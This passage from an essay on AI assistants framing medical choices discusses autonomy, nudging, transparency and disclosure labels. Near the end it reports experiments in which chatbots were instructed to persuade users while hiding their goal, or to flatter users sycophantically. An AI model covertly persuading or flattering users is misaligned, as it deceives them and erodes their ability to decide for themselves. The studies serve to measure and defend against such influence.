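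Smith's solution is to measure risk by how much special explanation the harm would need. A fatal toaster fire would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring and a failure to raise the alarm. Suppose instead that someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper will almost certainly survive, but if the gun did go off, the harm would need no special explanation. Smith proposes that we have a right that others not act in ways that could normally harm us, however improbable the harm is.

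Smith means physical injury and death, but we could try extending the idea to decisions. If the survival wording sways a patient, that needs no special explanation, because such wordings normally sway some people. All million patients would then have a complaint. But the mortality wording also sways people, in the other direction, so either wording would violate a million rights. Patients therefore can't have a right against being swayed at all. At most they have a right against avoidable risks, such as the risk from being given only one wording when giving both would have been easy.

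### Power over many people

Some political philosophers take the second option. They distinguish criticizing what one party does to another from criticizing the social structure that many such dealings produce, including who ends up with power and knowledge. They apply this distinction to systems that collect people's data and use it to influence them. A single targeted advertisement rarely changes anyone's mind and seldom does them much harm, so each person's complaint is weak. They add that a manipulator with a slim chance of success shows the target less disrespect than one who is sure to succeed. But a shift of a percentage point or two across a whole population can decide an election. In their view, the deeper fault is that a few companies hold this power and don't answer to the people it affects.

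They have in mind companies that use their systems for their own ends. When a framing is unplanned, nobody is exercising that power, but the developer still has it. It could change the wording tomorrow and alter 50,000 decisions, and patients probably wouldn't notice. Surgeons differ in how they explain risks, so their framings partly cancel out, and a patient who seeks a second opinion may hear the odds put differently. When a million patients ask the same model, they may all get the same slant, and asking it again won't help them detect it.

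A convention shared by all medical textbooks could influence as many patients as an AI assistant does, but no single author or publisher could change it at will. On the structural view, the convention would therefore be less objectionable, even though it would affect each patient in exactly the same way. That makes sense only if the structural criticism is about how much power some people have over others, rather than what happens to the patient. Since nobody has a personal right to a particular distribution of power, the criticism can be correct even if no user has been wronged.

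It also makes the remedy harder to choose. If developers correct the framings themselves, they gain even more control over how the public thinks about risk. The same philosophers see this problem with social media platforms, where a fix seems to require a stronger central authority. They trust neither the companies nor national governments with that role. They think people should decide collectively how to govern such systems, but admit that nobody yet knows how.

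### The case for saying that nobody is wronged

Many philosophers connect wronging with disregard. Lewinsohn (2024) sets out this view, which goes back to P. F. Strawson, in *‘I didn’t know it was you’* before criticising it. On this view, we demand that others give our interests proper weight when they decide how to act, and they wrong us when they don't, even if we benefit. A benefactor who helps us only for personal gain hasn't met the demand.

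The clinic company plainly fails it, because it cares more about bookings than about whether patients choose well. But suppose a developer gave patients' interests due weight, tested its assistant carefully, and had no way of knowing that a certain phrase would sway them. If the phrase leads a patient to a fatal operation, the patient is unlucky, but nobody has wronged them. We usually stop resenting someone when we learn that they took every reasonable precaution and couldn't have known, though we may still be upset.

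Lewinsohn's main objection concerns people whom the agent didn't expect to affect. Suppose you do something that you know will burn everyone in an office building. You have every reason to believe that Bertha, whom you care about deeply, is across town, but she is in the building and suffers severe burns. You didn't take her interests lightly, yet you have clearly wronged her, and not knowing she was there is no excuse. Lewinsohn holds that our social and legal practices ultimately determine who counts as a victim. In negligence law, for example, the test is whether a person turns out to belong to the endangered group, whatever the careless person thought of them individually.

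This fits assistants well, because developers know almost none of their users and could still owe care to a group such as "anyone who asks about a risky operation." But the objection doesn't show that a patient was wronged when the danger itself was unforeseeable. In Bertha's case, the danger to the people in the building was obvious, and only her presence was unexpected.

Slavny illustrates the difference with cases in which Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry. In one, nobody ever passes through the quarry, but a freak storm blows in Cat, who was paragliding miles away, and the explosion injures her. Ali doesn't wrong Cat. In another, hikers often cross the quarry and Ali carelessly fails to put up a fence. The hikers escape, but the storm blows Cat in and the explosion injures her. Her arrival was also unforeseeable here, but Slavny argues that Ali does wrong her, because he hurt her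 through carelessness about other people's safety. He should feel guilt towards her, not just the regret that anyone would feel after an innocent accident.

The heart patient could be in Cat's position. Suppose a developer knows that its assistant describes the risks of surgery in one-sided terms, and supplies it to a hospital anyway. One of the assistant's answers reaches the heart patient in another country through a chain of forwarded messages that nobody could have predicted. On Slavny's account, if the answer leads the patient to a worse choice, the developer has wronged them.

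A different fault might not have the same result. Suppose the developer's only fault was to train the model on pirated medical books. That wronged the books' authors, but the patient's bad choice is unrelated to what makes piracy wrong. Slavny offers a broad principle and a narrower one. Under the broad principle, harming someone through any wrongful act wrongs them, so the patient would have a complaint if the causal link is close enough. Under the narrower principle, the harm must resemble the danger that made the act wrong, so the patient would have no complaint. The narrower principle seems more plausible here, since the patient would have read the same sentence if the developer had paid for the books.

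A few philosophers think you can wrong someone without being at fault. According to Lewinsohn, Judith Jarvis Thomson held that if you flip a light switch and unforeseeably electrocute your neighbour, you have infringed the neighbour's claim against you, although you are not to blame. An unforeseeable framing that harmed the patient might infringe a claim in the same way. But Thomson agrees that guilt would be out of place, and presumably resentment would be too, so the patient would have been wronged but could demand little in response.

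### When the risk comes to nothing, or the choice turns out better

In the example with a million patients, 950,000 would have made the same choice whichever answer they read, but they might still have a complaint. In ordinary Russian roulette, if the chamber is empty and the sleeper never learns of it, most of us would agree with Smith that the player has violated the sleeper's rights. Some philosophers explain this by saying that the risk is itself a harm. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) describes their view that a risk can harm people by frustrating their preferences or setting back their interest in autonomy. The disregard view has a simpler explanation, that the player treats the sleeper's life as if it hardly mattered.

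On either explanation, these patients have little to complain about. A risk of being swayed by a word is far less serious than a risk of being shot, and an unplanned framing does not necessarily show disregard. If a developer carelessly exposed them to the framing, they may be entitled to an explanation, but it is hard to see what they would be compensated for.

The framing could also improve a decision. Suppose the patient has an exaggerated fear of surgery, the survival wording calms them, and the operation gives them twenty more years. According to *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Othello could complain about Iago's scheming even if his wife really had been unfaithful, because he would have reached a true belief in a bad way. Similarly, a patient could complain that the clinic company steered them, even if it steered them into the right operation.

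The philosopher Bowen explains that harmless wrongs are a problem for the leading theory of rights, the Interest Theory. On this theory, a person has a right only if their wellbeing matters enough to give someone else a duty. If the clinic company has made the patient better off, it isn't clear which interest its steering violated. One answer is that people have an interest in making important decisions for themselves. But Feinberg argues that being a good person is directly in someone's interest only if they have a lasting desire to be one. If the same is true of making one's own decisions, a patient who only wants to get well may have no such interest.

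Othello can complain that Iago manipulated him, but when an assistant's framing is unplanned, no one has set out to manipulate the user. A patient who chose better because of such a framing could at most complain that the developer was careless, and would probably be more grateful than resentful.

### What foreseeability changes

These verdicts depend little on whether an unplanned influence was trained in or arose as a by-product, so the table groups the two. It instead separates framings that a developer could have foreseen from those it could not.

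| View | Intended steering | Unplanned but foreseeable | Unplanned and unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy risk, compared with having no assistant | A wrong, if it leaves patients much less able to decide for their own reasons | Seldom a wrong, because leaflets and surgeons often have a similar slant | Not a wrong, because nobody could predict the risk |
| Autonomy risk, compared with a better answer | A wrong, if the effect is substantial | A wrong, if the effect is substantial and the developer could have avoided it | Not a wrong, because nobody could predict the risk |
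| Disregard | A wrong, because the company put bookings first | A wrong, if the developer gave the risk too little weight | Not a wrong |
| Harm through a wrongful act | A wrong, if it harms the patient | A wrong, if the developer was careless and it harms the patient | Not a wrong, unless the developer was at fault in some other way |
| Structural | Objectionable, but not as a wrong to one patient | Objectionable, but not as a wrong to one patient | Objectionable, but not as a wrong to one patient |

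Much then depends on how precisely a developer has to foresee the effect. The developer may not know that its assistant tends to say how many patients survive heart surgery rather than how many die. But researchers have known since the lung cancer experiment of 1982 that such wording can change medical choices, so the developer has reason to expect that some of its assistant's answers will do so.

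Slavny discusses the legal case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, in which Post Office workers left equipment unattended and a boy knocked a lamp into a hole, where it exploded and burned him. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns were foreseeable, even though nobody could have foreseen exactly how they would happen. Similarly, a developer shouldn't escape responsibility just because it didn't predict the exact phrase that influenced a user. But the description of what it should have foreseen can't be too general, because anyone can foresee that some sentence will influence somebody. "One-sided wording of surgical risks" seems about right, since it is specific enough for a developer to look for.

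An influence can also become foreseeable as soon as the developer receives evidence of it. Suppose a researcher sends the developer good evidence that the survival wording is moving 5% of patients towards surgery, and the developer does nothing. A patient who reads the answer a month later may have a complaint, even though one who read the same words before the evidence arrived may only have been unlucky.

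## If every answer frames the choice, which framings respect the user's autonomy?

Suppose a developer learns that its assistant is moving patients towards surgery by telling them that 90 of 100 people survive it. Changing the wording to "10 of 100 die" wouldn't remove the influence, because it would move patients towards drug treatment instead. The developer needs a way to decide which framings are acceptable.

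### What the inevitability argument proves

Defenders of nudging have long made the same point about employers and governments. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) use the example of a cafeteria, where the food has to go in some order. They conclude that influence is unavoidable, that opposing it in general is "a literal nonstarter", and that the cafeteria's director should pick the order that makes customers better off.

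The last step doesn't follow from the others. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, agree that any arrangement may influence people, but point out that critics of nudging never denied this. Paternalism is avoidable, since the director could maximise profits instead. She could even avoid nudging by moving the desserts so far away that fetching them is no longer easy. The argument therefore shows that some framing is inevitable, not that any particular framing is permissible. Otherwise the clinic company could defend its instructions by saying that the assistant had to mention one treatment first.

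Even the claim that some influence is unavoidable may be too strong. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects large enough to matter, and that some shrink with experience. People tend to overvalue things because they own them, but experienced traders do so less. Many choices can probably be worded in plenty of equivalent ways that lead to roughly the same decisions. This can be true of medical risks too. When Macchi and Zulato presented the lung cancer figures more clearly, the framing effect disappeared. A developer should look for clearer wordings like this before concluding that it has to push patients one way or the other.

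### Shaping a choice and leaving it alone

*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a 2010 essay by the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who accept that shaping people's choices is permissible when it is unavoidable but think it matters whether someone does it on purpose. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages during television programmes. This may threaten people's control over their own thinking more than a penalty for not wearing a seat belt does, because a driver who buckles up to avoid the penalty still makes a conscious choice. Hausman and Welch hold that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another, even if a chance arrangement would have distorted the decision just as much.

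This explains why the clinic company's instruction seems worse than a convention in medical writing. But it creates a problem for a developer that wants to improve its assistant's answers. While the developer doesn't know that the survival wording affects patients' decisions, it imposes its will on nobody. Once it chooses a new wording with those decisions in mind, it is deliberately shaping them, even if the new wording is fairer. Hausman and Welch can avoid part of this problem because they exempt measures, such as cooling-off periods, that counteract mistakes without favouring an option. Giving both wordings would probably qualify, but replacing the survival wording with the mortality wording would not.

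Ivanković and Moles argue that the difference between deliberate and chance arrangements becomes insignificant once the person in charge can reliably predict the effects of both. In their example, Carolyn, an expert cafeteria manager, loses her job after customers protest that her layout steers them. The remaining staff, who know nothing about behaviour, happen to set up nearly the same layout. James, an equally expert manager, then takes over, sees that the layout steers customers and leaves it alone. The customers have as much reason to complain about James as they had about Carolyn. A developer that measures the effect of its survival wording and keeps that wording is in James's position.

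The argument applies only when prediction is reliable. Ivanković and Moles contrast Carolyn with "Naïve Bill", a beginner who can predict the effect of just one arrangement. Customers may fairly complain if he uses it on them, because he could have refrained. Developers fall between the two. A developer that has tested two wordings against each other knows how their effects differ, so it knows what it would be doing by choosing either. But an assistant can phrase an answer in countless ways, and, like Bill, the developer can't predict the effects of most of them.

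*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices*, by Pedersen, also defends deliberate choice architecture. Since choice architects contribute to people's choices whatever they do, Pedersen thinks they may consider what they are contributing to, and that doing so doesn't substitute their judgment for other people's.

Ivanković (2019), in *The Liberal Politics of Behavioral Enhancement*, notes that undesigned influences tend to pull people in different directions, while those from a single designer pull the same way and are harder to resist. This is a reason to be wary of a developer that tries to improve everyone's choices, but a weaker reason to leave an assistant's accidental framings alone, because they may already reach all its users in the same form.

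### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves", not by the choice architect. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains this standard with three kinds of case. In two of them, the nudge helps people do something they already wanted to do. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so he is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Ted wants to stop smoking but can't until graphic warnings on the packets help him quit.

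Thomas is seriously ill and doesn't know whether to have an operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, he goes ahead and is content. If the doctor recommends against it and stresses what he could lose by having it, he declines and is just as content. He had no earlier preference for the doctor to respect, so both approaches meet the standard.

The doctor in this example changes the advice as well as the framing, but wording alone can cause the same problem. Suppose the heart patient would choose the operation after reading that 90 of 100 survive, and the drugs after reading that 10 of 100 die. Either way, the patient would later say they had chosen well. We can't use that approval to judge whether the framing was acceptable, because the framing produced it.

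In the original lung cancer experiment, the wording decided the choice of at least 17 in every 100 people. If it moved people in only one direction, 58 of the others would choose surgery with either wording and 25 would choose radiation. The standard gives a clear answer for these 83, whose choice doesn't depend on the wording, but none for the other 17.

Sunstein accepts that the standard doesn't always single out one nudge, but says it still rules out those that people would regret. To decide among the rest, he suggests studying directly which outcome is better for people's welfare, or finding out what informed people usually pick when they have to choose actively. Either could help a developer, but what most informed patients choose may not suit a patient with unusual priorities.

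The economist Sugden replies that Thomas's contentment may not last. Shortly before the operation, he might look at a medical website that frames the risks the other way and wish he had declined. If his judgment depends on the context, we can't use it to choose which context to put him in. Sugden thinks the standard therefore has to rely on "latent" preferences, meaning what Thomas would want if he were fully informed and free from error, and doubts that people have such preferences. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, similarly objects that, according to behavioural economics itself, people have no stable ranking of their options.

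Sugden's argument shows that a patient's satisfaction is poor evidence that the framing was fair. But in the example, Thomas changes his mind because the website emphasises something his doctor played down. If he had considered both sides before deciding, the website would have been less likely to unsettle him. A judgment he makes after seeing both framings still depends on context, but it has a better claim to be his own than one he would abandon as soon as he saw the other framing.

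### What the assistant could write instead

The simplest rule is for the assistant to keep its source's framing, so if the source gives a survival rate, the assistant repeats it. Others can check whether the assistant has followed this rule, and the developer doesn't have to decide how worried patients should be. But the by-product answer already follows the rule, since it reports survival as medical texts do. The rule would also require the assistant to repeat a clinic's sales pitch if its source were the clinic's web page.

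Conventions of medical wording get little correction, because patients rarely find out that a different sentence would have changed their minds. This weakens one possible defense of fidelity, that a convention shared by thousands of medical authors contains more wisdom than one developer's judgment. Koralus makes a similar case for science and markets, in which many people act independently and adapt to one another, but those systems work because they correct mistakes.

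Giving both wordings clearly helps when there is only one figure. "90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die" is three words longer than the original, and it spares the patient a calculation people seldom make unprompted. With more figures, giving both wordings makes the text harder to read. The lung cancer comparison had six figures, which some readers already misunderstood, and giving each one both ways would make twelve. Koralus also points out that a choice presented both ways can still produce an order effect. The patient reads "survive" before "die", and reads about one treatment before the other.

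The assistant could vary the order of the options at random. Suppose 62% of patients choose the operation when it comes first and 58% when it comes second. Random ordering would bring the overall figure to 60%, removing the slant across the whole population. But chance would then decide the treatment of about 4 patients in every 100, without giving them any more control over the decision. Still, a patient who asks twice may see the order change and realise that it means nothing.

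Asking the patient what matters most would do more for the individual. If the patient wants above all to attend a daughter's wedding in two months, the assistant has a good reason to begin with the immediate risk of the operation. A case like Thomas's then becomes more like Luke's, because there is a goal to judge the answer by. Asking also helps meet Graff's condition that decisions should fit a person's wider commitments.

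However, patients may not know what matters to them until they have compared the treatments, and any question about their priorities is itself framed. "How important is it to avoid dying in surgery?" may get a different response from "How important is it to be alive in five years?" A sycophantic assistant could also treat the reply as a hint about what the patient hopes to hear.

Thaler and Sunstein's own safeguard is that a nudge must be easy to resist. In Yashar Saghai's version, as Ivanković describes it, people must be able to notice the influence and stop themselves from acting on it. The heart patient is free to choose the drugs, but may not realise that the wording has made the operation more attractive. This standard also permits nudges in any direction, so the clinic company could promote surgery as long as patients could easily notice and resist the promotion.

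A boost builds people's skill at making decisions instead of steering them towards an option. The assistant could teach the patient to subtract any survival rate from 100, and to check that the figures for both treatments cover the same period. Unlike a better answer, these skills would also help when the patient reads a leaflet or talks to a surgeon. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hazards of Putting Ethics on Autopilot* recommends "ethical boosting" in workplaces, or encouraging employees to reflect. It warns that AI assistants that steer employees may gradually make them less willing and able to think about ethics. This is a prediction informed by research on nudging, not a measured effect of using assistants.

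Boosts take time and effort, and a frightened patient may want an answer rather than a lesson. The line between boosts and nudges also isn't sharp. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein counts labels as "educative" nudges, though they inform people as boosts do.

These approaches can be combined. For a decision as serious as heart surgery, asking briefly about the patient's priorities and then giving both wordings seems well worth the extra reading. Being faithful to the source matters more when someone wants to know what a particular document says, and random order is most useful when there is no reason to put either option first.

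### An assistant modelled on a philosophy tutor

Koralus proposes an assistant built around asking questions. Koralus argues that people will increasingly need AI to cope with the number of decisions they face, but that an assistant that steers them could become an "autocomplete for life". The proposed assistant is modelled on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to convert them to the tutor's own view.

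The goal is what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it whichever relevant questions they considered. They don't actually have to consider them all. For example, someone in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would have made the same choice after long reflection. If the delivery app accurately highlights what is most popular that day, the customer may order that instead for fear of missing out. The choice is then less their own, because fear of missing out isn't a reason they would stand by.

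Such an assistant might ask the heart patient, "Would you still choose the operation, knowing that 10 of 100 patients die in it?" It might also ask whether the patient has thought about the next two months as well as the next five years. If the patient's choice stays the same after these questions, it probably doesn't depend on the original wording. If the patient keeps changing their mind, they have at least learned that the decision is closer than the first answer made it seem. Koralus's approach doesn't determine which treatment such a patient should choose.

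Somebody still has to select the questions. Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's own view influences which ones come up, and that manipulators can ask questions too. In response, Koralus argues that the assistant must itself be trying to find the truth, and that users should control which sets of questions it draws on. They could adopt sets from communities they want to learn from, and assistants would compete in a market. Koralus also wants strong privacy, so that people don't censor themselves while thinking through a decision.

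This design is only an outline and has not been tested. Preference training could work against it by rewarding questions that are pleasant to answer. Giving users control makes it harder for one company to steer everybody, but it also lets people choose questions that never challenge them.

### Plant-based by default

Some advocates for animals and the environment want developers to steer users deliberately. They observe that assistants usually suggest meat or fish when someone asks for a quick dinner idea, and often recommend flying when someone asks for holiday plans. These are defaults in the loose sense that assistants tend to suggest them when the user hasn't been specific. They may not have been planned, since many ordinary recipes contain meat. The advocates propose that developers replace them with plant-based and low-emission suggestions, guided by what ethicists tend to think, and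 that assistants explain the policy and let users opt out.

They estimate the possible effect for ChatGPT by assuming that 1% of 500 million users ask about recipes each day, that half of those requests leave room for a plant-based suggestion, and that the suggestion changes 30% of the meals:

500,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 750,000 meals a day

At one animal per 30 meals, that would spare about 9 million animals a year. But the 30% is a guess, and if the true figure were 3%, the total would be about 900,000.

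An obvious objection is that this replaces an accidental nudge with a paternalistic one. The advocates accept the word "paternalism", but it doesn't fit very well because the policy is largely for the benefit of animals, not the user. For the same reason, the "as judged by themselves" standard offers it little support, except for users who already want to eat less meat. Even if users were happy with lentils, that wouldn't settle the matter, because they might have been equally happy with meat. In another of Sunstein's examples, George is content with cheap electricity from coal, and he is also content after his government automatically enrols him in wind power.

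The advocates reply that existing defaults aren't neutral, and the example of James supports this. A developer that knows its assistant habitually suggests meat, and could easily change this, is also making a choice by leaving it alone. But Ivanković and Moles stress that their argument doesn't favour any particular direction, so it would equally permit a developer to promote beef. The case for plant-based defaults has to rest on claims about animals and the climate, which many users would dispute or weigh differently. The developer could also avoid taking sides by offering one dish of each kind or asking what the user eats.

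Still, a plant-based default may leave users more control than the accidental wording about surgery does. Anyone who gets a lentil recipe can see that it contains no meat and ask for chicken, but the heart patient may never notice the effect of "survive". If the assistant also says why it suggested lentils, it comes close to the rational persuasion that Hausman and Welch prefer. The greater danger is probably that one company would push millions of people in the same direction, and that the next company to do so might have worse reasons.

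### Deciding what to think about

Choices about dinner and surgery may call for different standards because people don't want to think equally hard about both. Ivanković argues that people have a limited capacity for reflection, so they can't examine every influence on them, and would neglect what they care about if they tried. On this account, living autonomously largely means using that capacity where one wants to. Ivanković uses the philosopher Richard Double's term "management style" for how a person divides decisions between careful thought and habit. One person may plan every meal while another cooks whatever the assistant suggests, and both can be autonomous. A possible test for an unexamined decision is whether the person would have endorsed it if they'd had the attention to consider it.

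In Ivanković's example, Amy and Holden both think carefully about their main projects and leave everything else to habit. Amy's surroundings happen to suit her, so her habits mostly lead to choices she would want. Holden's surroundings don't suit him, so he buys things he doesn't need and makes choices at the doctor's that he later regrets. He must either take attention away from his main projects or put up with acting against his own wishes. Ivanković concludes that Amy is more autonomous than Holden, even if nobody set out to influence either of them. Unplanned framings can therefore reduce a user's autonomy whether or not they manipulate or wrong anyone.

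A management style also has limits. People who live entirely on autopilot are autonomous only if they endorse living that way, can check whether it serves their goals, and can change it. Ivanković is cautious about letting others steer our most important decisions, partly because we may develop our values by making such decisions ourselves.

An assistant could support different management styles by letting users say in advance where they want a quick suggestion and where they want to slow down. Someone might accept any recipe on a weekday but ask for both wordings, and a question or two, on medical subjects. This wouldn't protect users completely, because framing can affect even careful decisions. Ivanković argues that where some influence is unavoidable, choice architects should at least try to replace influences that are hard to resist with ones that are easier to resist. For the heart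 patient, that could simply mean stating the number of deaths next to the number of survivors.

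## Can an influence nobody intended pass a transparency test?

Telling people about an influence seems an obvious way to help them resist it. Many writers on nudging go further and accept a nudge only if it is transparent in some sense. They mostly have governments in mind, and a government that nudges people normally knows what it wants them to do. But an assistant's developer may not know that the assistant frames a choice in a particular way, and if nobody intended the framing, there is no aim to disclose.

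### How open a nudge has to be

The least demanding test is publicity, which Thaler and Sunstein take from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens, though it doesn't have to tell them about the policy. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level to improve people's diets passes if the manager would be happy to explain this to any customer who asked. Hausman and Welch think this test is too weak, and want governments to inform people about nudges even if the nudges then work less well.

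*Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2019) builds on a distinction that the philosopher Luc Bovens drew in 2009. Under type transparency, a government announces that it will use a certain technique, such as rearranging food in canteens, without revealing where or when. Under token transparency, it discloses every use, for instance with a sign next to each rearranged counter. Bovens finds type transparency too weak, because subliminal messages would be no more acceptable if a government admitted to using them. Token transparency seems too strict, because some choice architecture is unavoidable and a notice for every instance would be absurd. Nor does anybody expect a government to announce a law again each time it applies.

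Bovens takes a middle position, requiring that a watchful person be able to spot each nudge and identify the intention behind it, even if most people never do. Another philosopher, Andreas Schmidt, adds that this shouldn't take unreasonable effort.

Ivanković and Engelen ask what being watchful involves. If it means noticing only what an untrained person would notice, many useful nudges fail the test. If it means that everyone must learn to see through every nudge, people would have to devote attention to this that they would rather use elsewhere. The training might not work for framing, since the psychologists LeBoeuf and Shafir found that framing effects persist among people who think carefully. People could instead rely on expert whistleblowers, but then ordinary people would have little control of their own.

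Under their proposal, citizens learn the basics of how nudges work, the government keeps a public register of the nudges it uses, the public debates what those nudges are for, and experts in each field warn people about any it hasn't announced. People can then make most of their choices without thinking about nudges, and look more closely when something pushes them in a direction they don't like.

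Ivanković and Engelen use the survival and mortality wordings for surgery as one of their main examples of a nudge that is hard to see. A driver who brakes for a fake pothole painted on the road realises a moment later that it was a trick, but a patient who reads that 90 of 100 people survive an operation usually doesn't notice the wording's influence, even afterwards. They also think that finding out afterwards isn't good enough when a decision is especially important, such as buying a house, and heart surgery surely belongs in the same group.

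### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

One common reason for demanding transparency is that people can't resist what they can't see. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, set the argument out in steps:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
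4. So a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

They reject step 2. In their main example, the head of a company wants employees to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks, so he has the cafeteria put them at eye level and tells nobody. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years, finds something healthier and takes that instead. He resists the nudge easily, although he doesn't know that the placement could affect him or that anyone planned it.

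De Marco and Douglas add another case because a critic might reply that Jacob felt no temptation and so had nothing to resist. Liliana is on a diet and, like Jacob, doesn't know about the nudge. The snacks tempt her a little, but she reminds herself why she is dieting and walks on.

The critic could reply that Liliana resisted the snack and not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas accept that this is one kind of resistance, but they don't think it is the kind that matters morally. Suppose a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, and a customer who knows nothing about nudges buys the cake she would have bought anyway. By the critic's definition, she couldn't easily have resisted the nudge, so it would be open to a strong objection even though it hardly affected her.

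They conclude that the link between resistibility and transparency is weak at best. They consider only individual nudges aimed at individual people, and leave open whether there are other reasons to be transparent, such as holding nudgers to account.

Like Jacob, a heart patient who decided long ago never to have surgery can ignore the hopeful wording without knowing that it is hopeful. But many newly diagnosed patients, unlike Jacob and Liliana, don't have a goal that the nudge works against, and the wording helps form their preference. They can still refuse the operation, but after reading the answer they may no longer want to. So the argument from resistibility fails as a general rule, but the case for transparency is still good when people haven't made up their minds.

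### When there is no purpose to reveal

De Marco and Douglas also separate the facts that a nudger might disclose. In the clinic company's version of the heart patient case, these are a fact about the patient's surroundings (the answer reports how many people survive), a fact about its effect (this makes people more likely to choose the operation), and a fact about the nudger (the company chose the wording to get that effect). Anyone can read the survival figure on the screen. Trained-in and by-product influence also have an effect, whether or not the developer has noticed it, but neither involves a nudger, so there is no fact about a nudger to disclose. Raters' preference for the wording helps explain trained-in influence, but nobody planned to use that wording to influence the patient.

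The clinic company passes the publicity test only if it would be comfortable telling patients that it words the odds to sell operations. When the influence is unplanned, it makes more sense to apply the test to what the developer did decide, which was to reward answers that raters liked and to release the assistant without checking how it describes surgical risks. Few companies would want to explain those decisions to patients. If the test covered only deliberate policies on wording, a developer without one would seem to pass automatically because it would have nothing to defend. Once a developer has measured the effect of a wording, keeping that wording is also a decision it should be able to defend.

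The developer can easily achieve type transparency by publishing a statement that the wording of answers may affect users' choices. But because this statement would cover every framing the assistant produces, it would hardly help a patient with any particular one.

Taken literally, Bovens's own test is impossible for an unintended influence to pass, because it requires a watchful person to identify an intention and there isn't one. Looking for an intention could even mislead. A patient who correctly concludes that the assistant's developer would not profit from the operation may decide that the assistant's answer must be neutral. It would be better to ask whether a watchful person could notice the effect. The survival wording passes this test with some qualification, since a reader who knows about framing can work out the number of deaths. Many omissions would fail it, because if an assistant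 summarises a guideline and drops the pages on complications, nothing in the summary shows that they are missing.

Watchfulness is the safeguard best suited to unplanned influence. Ivanković and Engelen point out that people who understand behavioural techniques are also better able to resist influences nobody intended, and they expect experts to catch nudges that arise spontaneously. They mention doctors' framings as a case where even well-informed citizens may need experts' help. Patients need that help more with an assistant, because each patient sees one answer and a slant shows up only across many. Outside testers could ask the assistant thousands of medical questions and publish how its answers lean. A register of framings is harder to keep, because a developer can't list the ones it hasn't found.

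Ivanković and Engelen add that disclosing a hidden nudge makes it permissible only if people can then resist it. Experiments are needed to test whether people can resist a nudge once they know about it.

### Nudges that come with a notice

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews experiments in which researchers told only some participants about a nudge. In almost all of them, the nudge worked about as well with the notice as without it. In one exception, the default was to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity, and a notice about this lowered the share of people who gave from 62% to 50%. In several other experiments, at least one version of the notice made people more likely to go along with the nudge.

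This helps governments that want to nudge openly, but it also suggests that a notice may not protect patients. Ivanković and Engelen see two possible explanations when disclosure changes nothing. People may approve of the choice the nudge encourages, in which case there is little to worry about, or they may be unable to resist the nudge even when they know about it.

Michaelsen's review suggests a more mundane explanation, that many people don't take the notice in. In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the notice's content. In two other studies, about a third of participants noticed without a notice that one option was already selected, and a notice pointing this out raised that share to just under 60%.

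The experiments have other weaknesses. The researcher usually did the nudging, often to get participants to answer extra questions for no pay. Participants on online panels depend on researchers to approve their work, so they could have read a notice as an instruction to comply. The stakes were mostly small. The nudges were mainly defaults, with a few product placements and messages about what other people do, so the results are only indirect evidence about the wording of a medical risk.

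### Labels on chatbots

The clearest success for disclosure comes from an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade people with facts and not to reveal that it was doing so. Participants rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

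Support rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no label. It rose by 13.1 points in a second group, which saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. European law has required chatbot providers to tell users roughly the same thing since August 2026. The label did not reduce the increase in support. Almost everyone in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI, and 29.5% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

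A third group also read on the card that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. They saw which position it would argue for, the text of its instructions, the method it would use and a warning that it would conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative. The reduction in persuasion didn't depend on whether they had supported the policy beforehand.

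Half of the effect remained even though this notice was unusually frank and participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such notices may become less effective as people get used to them. The researchers also chose policies on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade.

Warnings about a tendency have worked less well. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. The others saw one of three banners: one identified the chatbot as an AI, one warned that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one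 added a sentence to that warning about harm to people's relationships and wellbeing. The table shows how each banner group differed from the group with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
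| The same, plus harm to relationships | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

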